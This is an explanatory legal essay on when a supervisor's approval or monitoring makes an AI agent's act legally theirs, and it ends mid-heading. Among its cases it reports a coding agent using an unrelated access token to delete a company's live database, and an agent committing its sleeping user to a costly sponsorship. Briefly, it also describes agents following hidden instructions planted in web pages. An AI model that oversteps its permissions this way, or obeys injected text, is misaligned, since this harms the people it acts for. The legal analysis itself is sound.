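# When a Human's Supervision Makes an AI Agent's Act Legally Their Own

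## What it means in law for an act to be someone's own

In law, attribution means treating an act as a particular person's act, and it comes before any decision about what that person owes. Usually nobody notices this step, because the person who signed the paper or spoke the words is plainly the one who acted. Attribution is harder when something stands between the person and the result. Today that is often an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools or accounts to carry out several steps towards a goal.

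Suppose a bakery owner tells an AI agent to reorder flour. The agent drafts an email ordering 400 sacks from the supplier, although the bakery normally orders 40. The owner is busy baking and clicks "approve" without reading the draft, and the email goes out in the bakery's name.

### Four questions about one click

The question of attribution is whether the owner ordered 400 sacks. People tend to conflate it with whether she has to pay, whether she deserves blame, and whether she wrote the email, but these questions can have different answers.

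A person can be liable for an act, meaning they have to pay for the harm it caused, even if the law doesn't attribute the act to them. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), for example, an employer is liable for a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence, that an employee commits within the scope of the job. The tort is still the employee's. (The Restatement is a summary of American judge-made law by a private body of judges, professors and practitioners. It is not a statute, but courts rely on it heavily.) A California statute in force since January 2026 also concerns only liability and leaves open whose act it was. As the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Another firm, Baker McKenzie, points out that defendants keep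 their other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability.

US copyright law also has its own rule for authorship, which generally requires a human author. The law firm Baker McKenzie warns that code an AI agent writes independently from high-level prompts may have no copyright protection. The baker could therefore owe money under an email that has no author for copyright purposes.

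Moral blame depends on facts that mostly don't matter in contract law, such as how reliable the agent had been and how clearly the screen showed the number. The supplier who has loaded the lorry still expects to be paid, even though a friend might well forgive the owner.

### Acting through another person

Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a set of teaching materials, starts from the idea that the law sometimes treats one person's actions as though another person had done them. The old maxim is *qui facit per alium facit per se*, meaning "whoever acts through another acts himself." Agency law determines when this holds between two people. The principal and the agent must both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The relationship is also fiduciary, so the agent must put the principal's interests first.

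An agent's act binds the principal if the agent had authority, which comes in two main kinds. An agent has actual authority if, at the moment of acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the act done. The belief can be reasonable even if the principal never mentioned the act. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the Postal Service $75. The boss said nothing about carriers or cost, so the assistant probably had authority to choose the expensive one. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) includes a variant in which the principal caps spending at $100, and an agent who spends $150 has to cover the extra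 $50 personally.

Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. If the bakery had a human buyer for years, dismissed him on Monday and told nobody, his order on Tuesday would probably still bind the bakery, because the supplier had no reason to doubt him. Desai and Riedl explain that without such rules, principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the bad ones, and soon nobody would deal with agents.

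The maxim does not apply to acts that cannot be delegated. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent who performs such an act has not performed it for the principal. Swearing an oath is a typical example.

### Adopting an act afterwards

A principal can also accept a deal that the agent had no authority of either kind to make. This is ratification, which the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* defines, quoting the Restatement, as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then counts as if the agent had actual authority from the start.

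Ratification requires knowledge, so it matters whether a supervisor read what they clicked to approve. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as Reporter (in effect, chief drafter) of the Restatement (Third), compares consent given before an act with consent given afterward. Consent in advance can be very general, covering everything the agent does for the principal without spelling out each deal. But to consent after the fact, according to *Ratification*, the principal must know all the material facts, and an open-ended expression of approval has no effect.

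She illustrates this with *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without the client's authority, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client then recovered $25,000 from the state bar's fund for such victims. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court refused to find ratification without looking further at the facts, because nothing the client signed indicated that taking the fund's money would approve the lawyer's actions.

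Other authorities state the knowledge requirement at least as strongly. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, the principal must have made a "conscious and affirmative decision" with complete knowledge of the relevant events. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* extend the requirement to ratification that a court infers from conduct. India has a similar rule. Under LawX's *Section 198 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, a ratification has no effect if the person's knowledge of the facts is "materially defective". Under an old opinion that the Arkansas courts publish, however, a principal who deliberately stayed ignorant can't rely on that ignorance.

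Under these rules, the timing of the baker's click matters. If a human assistant had drafted the email and the owner had approved it without reading it, she would have authorized it in advance, because advance authorization requires only general consent. If the assistant had sent the email first and the owner had then clicked "OK" on a notice she didn't read, she would have a decent argument that she ratified nothing, unless she had avoided reading it on purpose. The argument would weaken once she started baking with the flour, because a court can infer consent when a principal knowingly keeps the benefit. If she did ratify, she would generally have to accept the whole deal. DeMott notes that ratification also makes the principal answerable for misrepresentations the agent used to get the contract.

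### Why a program is a tool and not an agent

All of that assumes a human assistant. Software doesn't fit the definition, for reasons beyond the word "agent" having different meanings in law and in computing.

To be an agent in law, one must be a person, meaning an entity that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. A company qualifies, and so does a child for many purposes. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, cite the Restatement's comparison of a child with a computer. A child who orders goods online with a parent's permission can bind the parent, but the computer the child uses is not the parent's agent "because it is not a person". Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, excludes machines and programs even when they serve as intermediaries. A program cannot agree to act under someone's control, which the definition of agency requires, and it cannot owe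 loyalty. Desai and Riedl observe that agency law disciplines agents with the threat of personal liability, which does not work on software because it has no awareness of penalties and no money to lose.

The Restatement classes a program as an "instrumentality" of the person who uses it, in the same category as an animal or an object. In its illustration, an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from the neighbourhood store, on the understanding that the owner will pay later. When the dog one day goes without any instruction, the owner still owes for the beer. Seng and Tan explain that an agent acts on the principal's behalf, but when the principal uses an instrument, it is the principal who acts.

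This makes attribution to the user easier because it removes a stage of the inquiry. With a human buyer, a court has to find actual authority, apparent authority or ratification before the order binds the bakery. If the buyer broke a 40-sack limit that the supplier knew about, the order probably fails. A tool has no authority to exceed, so on a strict instrument view the owner ordered 400 sacks, and she needs some other doctrine, such as the law of mistake, to escape the order. Seng and Tan report that some scholars want software to count as a legal agent so that users can disown behaviour they never planned. But someone must then absorb the loss. The human agent in the courier example could pay the extra $50, but a program can't, so the supplier would bear the cost.

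The instrument view has uncomfortable results when nobody asked for anything like what the agent did. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent hit a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. If the agent was PocketOS's tool, then PocketOS deleted its own database. That conclusion sounds odd, but less so given that it leaves open whether a vendor should pay.

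The Restatement, which dates from 2006, classes programs as instrumentalities only "at present". Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, reads those words as leaving room for change, and argues that the drafters had only simple automated programs in mind. But DeMott has since looked at the newer systems and kept to her position. Her forthcoming article, reviewed in Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), describes agentic AI as an instrumentality that its developer creates and its user deploys, "and not the common law agent of either". Scholars disagree about whether that is the best account, but it is the orthodox one, and US statutes on "electronic agents" start from much the same premise.

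Practising lawyers still use the vocabulary of authority for AI agents. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that settings and permission toggles could be evidence of express authority, and that a user who repeatedly lets the agent do a kind of task without stepping in may have given implied authority. The analogy is useful because it directs attention to what the user actually set up. It fits ratification less well, because ratification means adopting an act "done by another", and if the program is only a tool, there is no other person whose act the owner could adopt.

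### Four forms of supervision

The click is only one way of supervising an AI agent. Most cases involve one of four forms of supervision, which differ in what the person knows when the act takes effect and what they can still change.

| Form | What the person does | What the person knows | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live direction | Decides each word or move as the machine delivers it | The act itself, as it happens | Any word or move, until delivery |
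| Approval | Accepts or rejects a specific act that the machine proposes | Whatever the proposal shows, if the person reads it | That act, before it takes effect |
| Standing instructions | Fixes templates, parameters or mandates in advance | The rule, but not the individual act | Later acts, by rewriting the rule |
| Monitoring | Watches the machine act by itself and can step in | What is visible at the time, perhaps with a delay | An act still under way, if the person notices soon enough |

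The baker would be using live direction if she dictated the email line by line, and standing instructions if she had told the agent to reorder whenever stock fell below ten sacks. She would be monitoring if orders went out automatically while she watched a list of them. Her actual supervision took the form of approval, but she knew only that an order for flour was going out, so her knowledge was closer to that of someone who had given standing instructions.

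Control, as agency law uses the term, does little to distinguish the four. Desai and Riedl quote the Restatement's comment that a principal must keep the ability to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. A person who merely monitors can usually do all of that. Control in this sense doesn't require involvement in every decision, and it matters a good deal whether a particular rule requires control, knowledge or both.

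### Contract, tort, crime and regulation

Contract, tort and criminal law can treat the same click differently because they protect different things. Contract law protects the supplier's reasonable reliance on the email, so what the owner privately knew counts for little. Tort law is about who should bear a loss. If the email had also contained a false accusation against a rival bakery, a court would probably consider how careful she had been as well as whose name was at the bottom. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, which is hard to find in someone who didn't know what the message contained.

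Regulators mostly want someone to remain answerable for what an AI agent does. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Some rules go further and require meaningful review, meaning human examination substantial enough for the outcome to count as the reviewer's own judgment. Approving a draft order with a click, without reading it, could fall short of that standard and still bind the bakery to pay for the flour.

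## Theories of whose act it is when a machine acts under supervision

Agency law can settle whether a human assistant's order binds the bakery. Lawyers and philosophers have offered at least eight answers to the separate question of why a machine's order should count as the owner's own act. These answers differ on two versions of the flour story. In one, the AI agent shows the owner an order for 400 sacks and she approves it after one second. In the other, the agent sends orders by itself while a list of them scrolls past on a second screen. She could cancel the order for 400 sacks but doesn't notice it.

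### The program as a tool

On the orthodox legal view, a program isn't a person, so it can only be its owner's instrument, which means she ordered the flour herself. Critics doubt that "instrument" still fits a program that does things nobody expected. Seng and Tan answer that surprising behaviour isn't the same as independent behaviour. The first Ariane 5 rocket flipped 90 degrees 37 seconds after launch, and an inquiry traced the failure to a simple software bug. When the Go-playing program AlphaGo made its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, commentators thought it was a mistake, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Seng and Tan argue that both machines stayed within parameters that people had set, even though nobody foresaw the results.

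But they wrote in 2021 about systems that could handle only a limited range of tasks. Desai and Riedl point out that engineers could in principle list every response of older software, whereas agents built on large language models have no obvious limit to the actions they can generate. This difference weakens the argument from parameters but not the argument from personhood, which depends on legal status.

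Another objection to the tool view, which Chopra and White raise in *Artificial Agents*, is that making users answer for a tool's erratic behaviour is unjust and economically inefficient. Their 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, uses automatic bidding on eBay to distinguish three kinds of error. The bidder may set the wrong maximum (a specification error), the software may fail to apply a correct maximum (a malfunction), or it may make a deal the bidder never authorized (an induction error). They argue that the tool view makes the bidder primarily liable for all three.

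Seng and Tan reply that an eBay auction involves three tools: one for the seller, one for the bidder and one that eBay uses to settle the sale. The seller and the bidder are each responsible for mistakes in setting up their own tool, and eBay, which developed and operates all three, is responsible for malfunctions. This works well on a platform where everyone has dealt with the same company. But the flour supplier has probably never dealt with whoever built the bakery's agent. The supplier will still hold the bakery responsible, and the owner will herself have to pursue the developer.

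### The program as an agent with authority

Chopra and White prefer to apply the same rules of authority that govern human agents. They argue that an intermediary with authority needn't be a legal person, since Roman slaves weren't legal persons but could make contracts that bound their masters. The range of contracts a program has the instructions, permissions and means to conclude can serve as its actual authority. An order within that range, or within the program's apparent authority, is the owner's, and she can disown any other.

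They insist that autonomy and unpredictability are different things. A good employee makes many decisions alone and still stays within known bounds, and a program can do the same. They also don't think it matters much that a program has no mind. If a shopping website emails the buyer the right details and updates the seller's records, they see no reason for a court to require more understanding from it than from the telephone clerk it replaced.

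Desai and Riedl object to applying agency law so directly, partly because actual authority requires a reasonable belief and it is unclear what in a program would count as one. Seng and Tan add a problem about remedies. A human agent who claims authority they lack breaks an implied promise to the other party, who can sue. A program can't make such a promise, and enforcing it against the program's owner would make the owner both principal and agent. Chopra and White accept that nobody could sue the program, but argue that people seldom rely on this kind of claim and that the other party might have a product liability claim against the designer. A product liability claim may not help a flour supplier who has lost only money, since that law mainly covers injury and property damage.

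The idea has nonetheless gained new defenders. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate a system's legal status from attribution, and argue that attribution through agency can serve the practical purposes of personhood proposals "without importing their normative freight", meaning the moral commitments those proposals carry. Desai and Riedl prefer to treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and to leave much of the prevention to engineers. A spending limit in the agent's interface with the supplier would block the 400-sack order, whereas a legal limit on authority only determines who pays afterwards.

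### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what the defendant intended or knew, but AI programs don't have intentions as humans do. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that, unless the law changes, a business could escape such rules by handing the work to a program. They take it as a principle that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one.

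Ayres and Balkin would close the loophole in two ways. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and they would judge the people who design, deploy and use it by objective standards. That usually means reasonable care, but a firm that lets AI perform a fiduciary's job would owe the highest care. In contract, a principal could not object that she didn't know what her AI agent was doing. Although Ayres and Balkin call programs "agents", their position is close to the tool view, because they treat the program as a technology and only the people behind it as responsible actors. They say more about who should be liable than about whose act it was.

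Requiring proof of a guilty mind can protect speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that the speaker understood their threatening effect, because people who fear being punished for honest mistakes will censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be deterred from speaking. They are right about the program, but the person using it can be deterred. They partly allow for this by applying ordinary defamation rules to a person who prompts a model and publishes the result, though they add a duty to take reasonable steps to check it.

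Ayres and Balkin's theory also makes people liable for careless supervision, which assumes that careful supervision would help. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that monitoring will be effective when agents act very fast and make decisions that people can't interpret. Ayres and Balkin could answer that they would also regulate the choice to use AI. If no reasonable person could have caught the 400-sack order on a scrolling list, the owner's mistake may have been to rely on the list.

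### The interaction between person and machine

Courts could also look at how the person and the program worked together. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of the difference between acting together and merely acting side by side. For Bratman, each person must intend that they do the thing together and must include the other's contribution in their plan. They must also respond to each other, stay committed, and know that the other meets these conditions. Two cooks making a wedding cake together would normally meet them.

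Yao doesn't think AI systems meet these conditions. An AI agent breaks a goal into steps, adjusts to feedback and remembers earlier turns, so it seems cooperative enough that users relax their oversight. Harm tends to follow when the agent doesn't act as a cooperating person would. Yao argues that tort law already has the right variables for these cases: who controlled the means, what the user authorized, who relied on whom, what was foreseeable, and how far the machine departed from its task.

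Yao's method uses the log of the interaction to classify the harmful step. A court would check whether a human had set an objective, whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that objective to the step, whether the step fell within the program's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. If the program chose its own means to a goal the user set, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose methods the client generally isn't responsible for. If the program substituted a goal of its own, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the old legal term for abandoning the job for private purposes. The user is then no longer responsible, and the developer faces strict liability for a defective design. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, had made a similar point about HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which became the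 agent "of no one" at some stage before it turned murderous.

One of Yao's cases shows how the choice of theory can change who is liable. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. On a strict tool view, the agreement was Heyneman's own act, even though he was asleep. In Yao's view, he authorized the goal but never saw or accepted this way of reaching it, so the developer or deployer may be liable for leaving out a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

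The contractor analogy might encourage users to look away, because a user who controls less is liable for less. Yao replies that knowingly switching an agent to autonomous mode also appears in the log and can increase the user's share of the fault, though it doesn't authorize every consequential act. Yao concedes that nobody has tested the framework against court outcomes and that users may grow so used to confirmation requests that they stop reading them. The framework is also a theory of tort, so it can't settle whether the Davos organizers had a contract.

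### The responsibility gap and the person in the loop

Morally, the trouble may be that no one is a fair target. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, published in 2004, argued roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. Makers and operators of machines that learn cannot, in principle, predict what those machines will do.
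3. So for some of what these machines do, it would be wrong to hold the maker or the operator responsible.

Society must then either stop using the machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap. Krook (2026) extends the argument to AI agents in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, arguing that the program has no legal personhood or guilty mind, and that neither the developer nor the user who prompted it can foresee its actions.

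The first premise may be too demanding. A dog owner can't predict which visitor the dog will bite, but we blame her for leaving the gate open. Similarly, Yao reports that some scholars argue that failures of AI systems are foreseeable as a class, even when nobody could have foreseen the particular one. A defender of the gap can answer that this shows only that somebody should have taken care, not who. Krook describes how many parties may be involved, including whoever wrote the system's built-in instructions, the user, and other agents the system interacted with.

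The main objection to putting a person in the loop with a button, and treating the result as that person's act, is that the person may take the blame despite having little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organization behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close. The valve was stuck open, and operators who thought it was shut bore much of the blame.

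Elish's objection shows that a person's presence doesn't prove control. It is strongest for an employee told by a company to watch a screen, and weaker for the bakery owner, who chose the agent and hoped to profit from it. It also concerns blame more than contract. If a bakery clerk clicks "approve" without a real chance to check, it may be unfair to discipline the clerk but still fair to make the bakery pay for the flour.

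### What control would have to involve

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions that could connect a person to a machine's act when a button alone isn't enough. The paper was prompted largely by the debate over autonomous weapons. First, the system must track the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons, or the facts that bear on them, change. Second, its behaviour must trace back to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what the system can do and appreciates that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea is that people control their own actions by responding to reasons, and can control a machine if it responds to the same reasons.

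Neither condition requires a person to be nearby. An unwatched agent that would have cut the order to 40 sacks because the storeroom was full may be under better control than one that asks a person to click "approve" every time.

It is hard to decide whose reasons are relevant. The owner wants cheap flour, the supplier wants clear orders, and the agent's developer may want to favour certain suppliers. Tracing can also lead to an engineer who understands the system thoroughly but has never heard of the bakery. Defenders can reply that both conditions come in degrees and are meant to guide design, and that several people may share control. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory more useful for criticizing a system than for identifying whose act a given order was.

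Sven Nyholm gives a more direct answer in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He grants that self-driving cars and military robots have a limited kind of agency, since they pursue goals in response to their surroundings. But he argues that they act as junior partners in a collaboration with people, who set their goals, supervise them, and can stop or modify them. He compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The adult is responsible even if the child does most of the work. Nyholm concludes that there is much less room for responsibility gaps than Matthias feared.

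The comparison assumes an adult who knows what the child is doing. A human supervisor who can't follow what an AI agent is doing looks more like Elish's operator. Nyholm's account partly avoids this problem because it depends on who actually sets the goals and who can change the machine. If a carmaker monitors a car and keeps updating its software, that may be the company more than the person in the driver's seat.

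### Agreeing to answer for the machine

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that someone of high enough standing, such as a military commander, could close the gap by voluntarily accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They call this a "blank check". They argue that people can create obligations by agreement, so a commander can accept this one as a condition of holding office, even without any causal link to the particular act.

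But blame doesn't seem to move by agreement. A man who volunteers to take the blame for his brother's theft doesn't become a thief. Maximilian Kiener accepts this in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) and defends a more modest version, in which people can make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system causes, before or after it happens. An answerable person owes the victims a response, such as an explanation or an apology, but doesn't necessarily deserve punishment. The proposal still requires people to accept this role freely and with an understanding of what it involves. An employer that makes junior staff sign for an AI agent's work could turn them into a moral crumple zone.

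### What the accounts predict

| Account | Owner approves after one second | Owner monitors and misses the order |
|---|---|---|
| Tool (Seng and Tan) | Her act, however briefly she looked | Her act; careless monitoring may also be negligent |
| Agent with authority (Chopra and White) | Her act, because the click authorizes this order | Her act only if the order was within the agent's actual or apparent authority |
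| Risky agent (Ayres and Balkin) | She is bound in contract; in tort, it matters whether a reasonable person would have looked longer | She is bound in contract; in tort, it matters whether her supervision and her choice to use the agent were reasonable |
| Interaction (Yao) | Responsibility leans towards her if the screen made the order clear | It leans towards the developer, unless she knowingly gave the agent free rein |
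| Responsibility gap (Matthias) | She is responsible if one second was enough to grasp the order | Possibly nobody is responsible |
| Meaningful human control (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | The click matters little if the agent ignores her reasons | The same test applies, so she may have more control than a hurried approver |
| Supervised collaboration (Nyholm) | She is responsible as the one who sets the goal and can stop the agent | She is still responsible, perhaps along with a company that manages the agent |
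| Taking responsibility (Kiener) | She is answerable only if she understood the click as a commitment to answer | She is answerable if she made that commitment earlier |

Court rulings can test some of these predictions. A contract ruling that depended on how many seconds someone spent reading would be hard to reconcile with the tool view. A ruling that bound a user to a deal the program had no permission to make, and that the other side had no reason to think she had authorized, would support the tool view against Chopra and White. Moral theories are harder to test this way, because a court may have good commercial reasons to bind someone who deserves no blame. Experiments can show whether people blame the nearest human, but if they do, that could mean either that the nearest human is responsible or that Elish is right about how people misplace blame.

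## Statutes and model laws on contracts and signatures made by machines

Long before anyone sold AI agents, legislators considered whose act it is when a machine places an order, and they mostly treated the machine as a tool of the person using it. Under their texts, a contract made by a program generally binds the program's user, even if nobody reviewed the contract. The texts differ more on what the user can do when the program does something she didn't want.

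### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The main American text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. The commissioners write model statutes that each state can enact. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted UETA, with minor variations. The act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances.

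The drafters wanted to remove obstacles to electronic commerce without changing contract law itself. One obstacle was the argument that a contract needs people who intend to make it at the time. Section 14 removes this obstacle by allowing two parties' programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. A program and a person can also form one. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

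The statutory term for such a program is "electronic agent", meaning one used independently to start an action or respond to a message, "without review or action by an individual". Despite the name, the drafters regarded it as a tool, whose user is responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. In their example, a carmaker's computer orders parts when stock data fall within preset limits. The contract can be valid whether the supplier's computer confirms the order by itself or an employee reviews it first.

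This definition suits standing instructions and monitoring. It doesn't really suit approval, because a program that waits for the bakery owner's click depends on action by an individual. The order is still hers under ordinary contract law, since she sends it herself.

The drafters also thought that artificial intelligence programs might one day learn from experience and write their own instructions, and that courts could then read the definition of an electronic agent "accordingly". They didn't say whether such a program would still be a tool. Proskauer suggests that the tool comparison may fail if programs acquire something like a will of their own. A court could reject the comparison and still apply section 14, because the section doesn't mention the program's will.

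Another of Proskauer's criticisms already applies to current technology. The comment about programming and use seems to assume that a machine's programmer and its user want the same thing. But a developer might design a shopping agent to favour a particular seller, even when that seller's offers are worse for the user. Proskauer doubts that this alone would let the user pass the contract on to the developer, but expects larger conflicts of interest to raise harder questions.

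### Proving whose order it was

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". This test is nearly circular because the drafters left the rules of attribution to existing law. Their comment gives three examples of purchase orders attributable to the same person: she types her name on one, an authorized employee types it on another, and her computer issues the third under her name when stock data reach a set level. The drafters wanted to make sure that nobody attributes the order to the machine.

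The other party can prove attribution in any manner. Evidence can include passwords, encryption keys, the parties' past dealings and a "security procedure", which is a method for checking who sent a message or whether it changed on the way. A weak procedure still counts as evidence but carries less weight. Even after a court attributes an order to someone, the order's legal effect depends on the context and any agreement between the parties.

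### Malfunction and hijacking

One objection to attribution this strict is that it ignores malfunction and hijacking. It seems harsh to call an order the user's own act if the program garbled the quantity or an intruder used the program to order goods for himself.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats the hijacking of an account as a matter of attribution under section 9. An intruder's order isn't the account holder's act, and she can bring evidence of forgery. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws expected that a supplier might then need a security procedure to show that the order came from her business.

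Malfunction is mainly a matter for the law of mistake, by way of section 10. That section covers changes and errors in messages between the parties, such as an order for 100 widgets that the buyer's system turns into 1,000. It has three rules:

1. If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of any error the other would have caught by following it too.
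2. An individual who makes a slip while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the result if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the slip, return or destroy whatever arrived, and have taken no benefit from it. The parties can't contract out of this rule.
3. In all other cases the ordinary law applies, including the law of mistake and the parties' contract.

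A user whose own AI agent makes an error usually has to rely on the law of mistake. The statute's rule about slips protects an individual dealing with "the electronic agent of another person", and the drafters' comment limits it to human error. It could help a customer who mistypes a quantity into a shop's AI assistant, but not one whose personal agent misreads a clear request. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an analysis of shopping agents by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, goes further than the statute when it suggests that users can escape purchases their agents make if they had no chance to correct an error.

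This scheme worked for the machines of 1999, but AI agents have made one kind of hijacking harder to classify. Instead of stealing a password, an attacker can now hide instructions in a web page that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them. The resulting order comes from the bakery's own account with the right credentials, so a security procedure would trace it to the bakery. The wording of section 9 allows a court to treat the order either as a forgery, which isn't the owner's act, or as the product of a malfunctioning tool, which leaves her with the law of mistake.

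### The condition that federal law leaves open

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (text on Justia), a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act has no test for when an action is legally attributable. Baker McKenzie concludes that electronic agents can bind people under this provision, but that courts have room to decide when attribution is appropriate.

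The clause removes one objection to a contract but does not make any contract binding. Consistent with the Act, a court could take the tool view and attribute whatever the program did to its user, or follow Chopra and White's approach and first ask whether the deal was within the program's authority. Proskauer reads the clause as leaving whether a contract is binding to the terms of service or general contract law.

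E-SIGN defines an electronic agent much as UETA does, but it refers to review by an individual "at the time of the action or response". A program therefore remains an electronic agent even if someone checks all its orders the next morning.

E-SIGN's lack of a test matters less in states that have enacted UETA, because enacting it generally lets a state displace E-SIGN. It matters most in New York, whose own electronic signature law doesn't mention electronic agents. Proskauer thinks a New York court might apply E-SIGN's clause or look to UETA and its comments for guidance.

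### The user under the UNCITRAL model law

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations' Commission on International Trade Law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it published with a guide that explains each article (UNCITRAL, 2025). In *From Code to Consent*, Kern argues that the Commission's earlier texts on electronic commerce do not adequately address AI's autonomy, and that differences between national laws hinder cross-border trade.

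A model law has no force until a state enacts it. UNCITRAL's overview of 1 September 2026 shows which states have enacted its earlier model laws but has no column for this one, so it doesn't show whether any state has enacted it. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce eventually spread to more than 100 jurisdictions, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, which also describes a new Commonwealth text intended to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's later model laws.

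The Model Law covers any computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The drafters included "necessary" so that a system wouldn't fall outside the law merely because a person oversees it. This definition therefore fits better than UETA's when a person approves an agent's orders. Under Article 5, the lack of human review is not by itself a reason to deny a contract's validity.

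Article 7 attributes an action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on, such as the rules of a trading platform both have joined. Without such an agreement, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The user can't defeat attribution solely by showing that the outcome was unexpected.

The user can be hard to identify when a business rents an agent that another company built and runs. According to UNCITRAL's guide, the user is the person with the strongest link to the action. A court would judge this objectively, from factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the contract's purpose, and trade custom. The user doesn't need to know about the individual operation, and her state of mind doesn't matter.

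A bakery that rents a purchasing agent, sets its limits and receives the flour would almost certainly be the user. If the agent's developer secretly steered orders to sellers that paid the developer a commission, the developer would have some control and benefit too. The guide doesn't rank the factors, but the bakery would probably still be the user because it deployed the agent to buy flour. The Model Law doesn't affect any claim the bakery has against the developer, though.

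Article 7 uses "attribution" more narrowly than UETA does. It links an action to a person instead of to the machine, but doesn't settle whether a message came from the person it names. UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce covers that question and sometimes lets the recipient rely on a message that an unauthorized person sent. Someone whose password is stolen could therefore be worse off under the 1996 Model Law than under UETA.

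Article 10 also prevents a party that breaks a legal rule from escaping the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise. The guide extends this to breaches of contract. The drafters considered requiring a system's operator to ensure that the system complies with the law, but the operator may be an outside company, and they decided to focus on the contracting parties.

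### When the other side can't rely on a surprise

The Model Law starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated systems produce. Article 8 makes an exception, which is optional for states because existing contract law might already deal with unexpected outputs, and a new rule could interfere with that law.

Under Article 8, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Both conditions must hold, so even the bakery's 400-sack order would stand if the supplier had no reason to doubt it. The parties can agree on a different rule.

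The article covers programming errors, transmission errors, interference by outsiders, and unexpected results from systems that worked as designed. It would therefore apply to an agent that obeyed a hidden instruction on a web page. The order would be the bakery's, but a supplier who should have realized the bakery didn't expect the order couldn't rely on it.

The test of what the user could have expected is objective, so information about the system can count against her. If the developer warned her that the agent sometimes misreads quantities, she will find it harder to show that nobody could have expected it to misread one. The guide softens this a little by accepting that users may not readily understand technical information.

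UNCITRAL also considered a rule on how to establish what a person intends or knows when a machine acts for them. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone deployed it. The drafters left the question to judges, who have had to deal with it in disputes over trading algorithms.

### What supervision can still change

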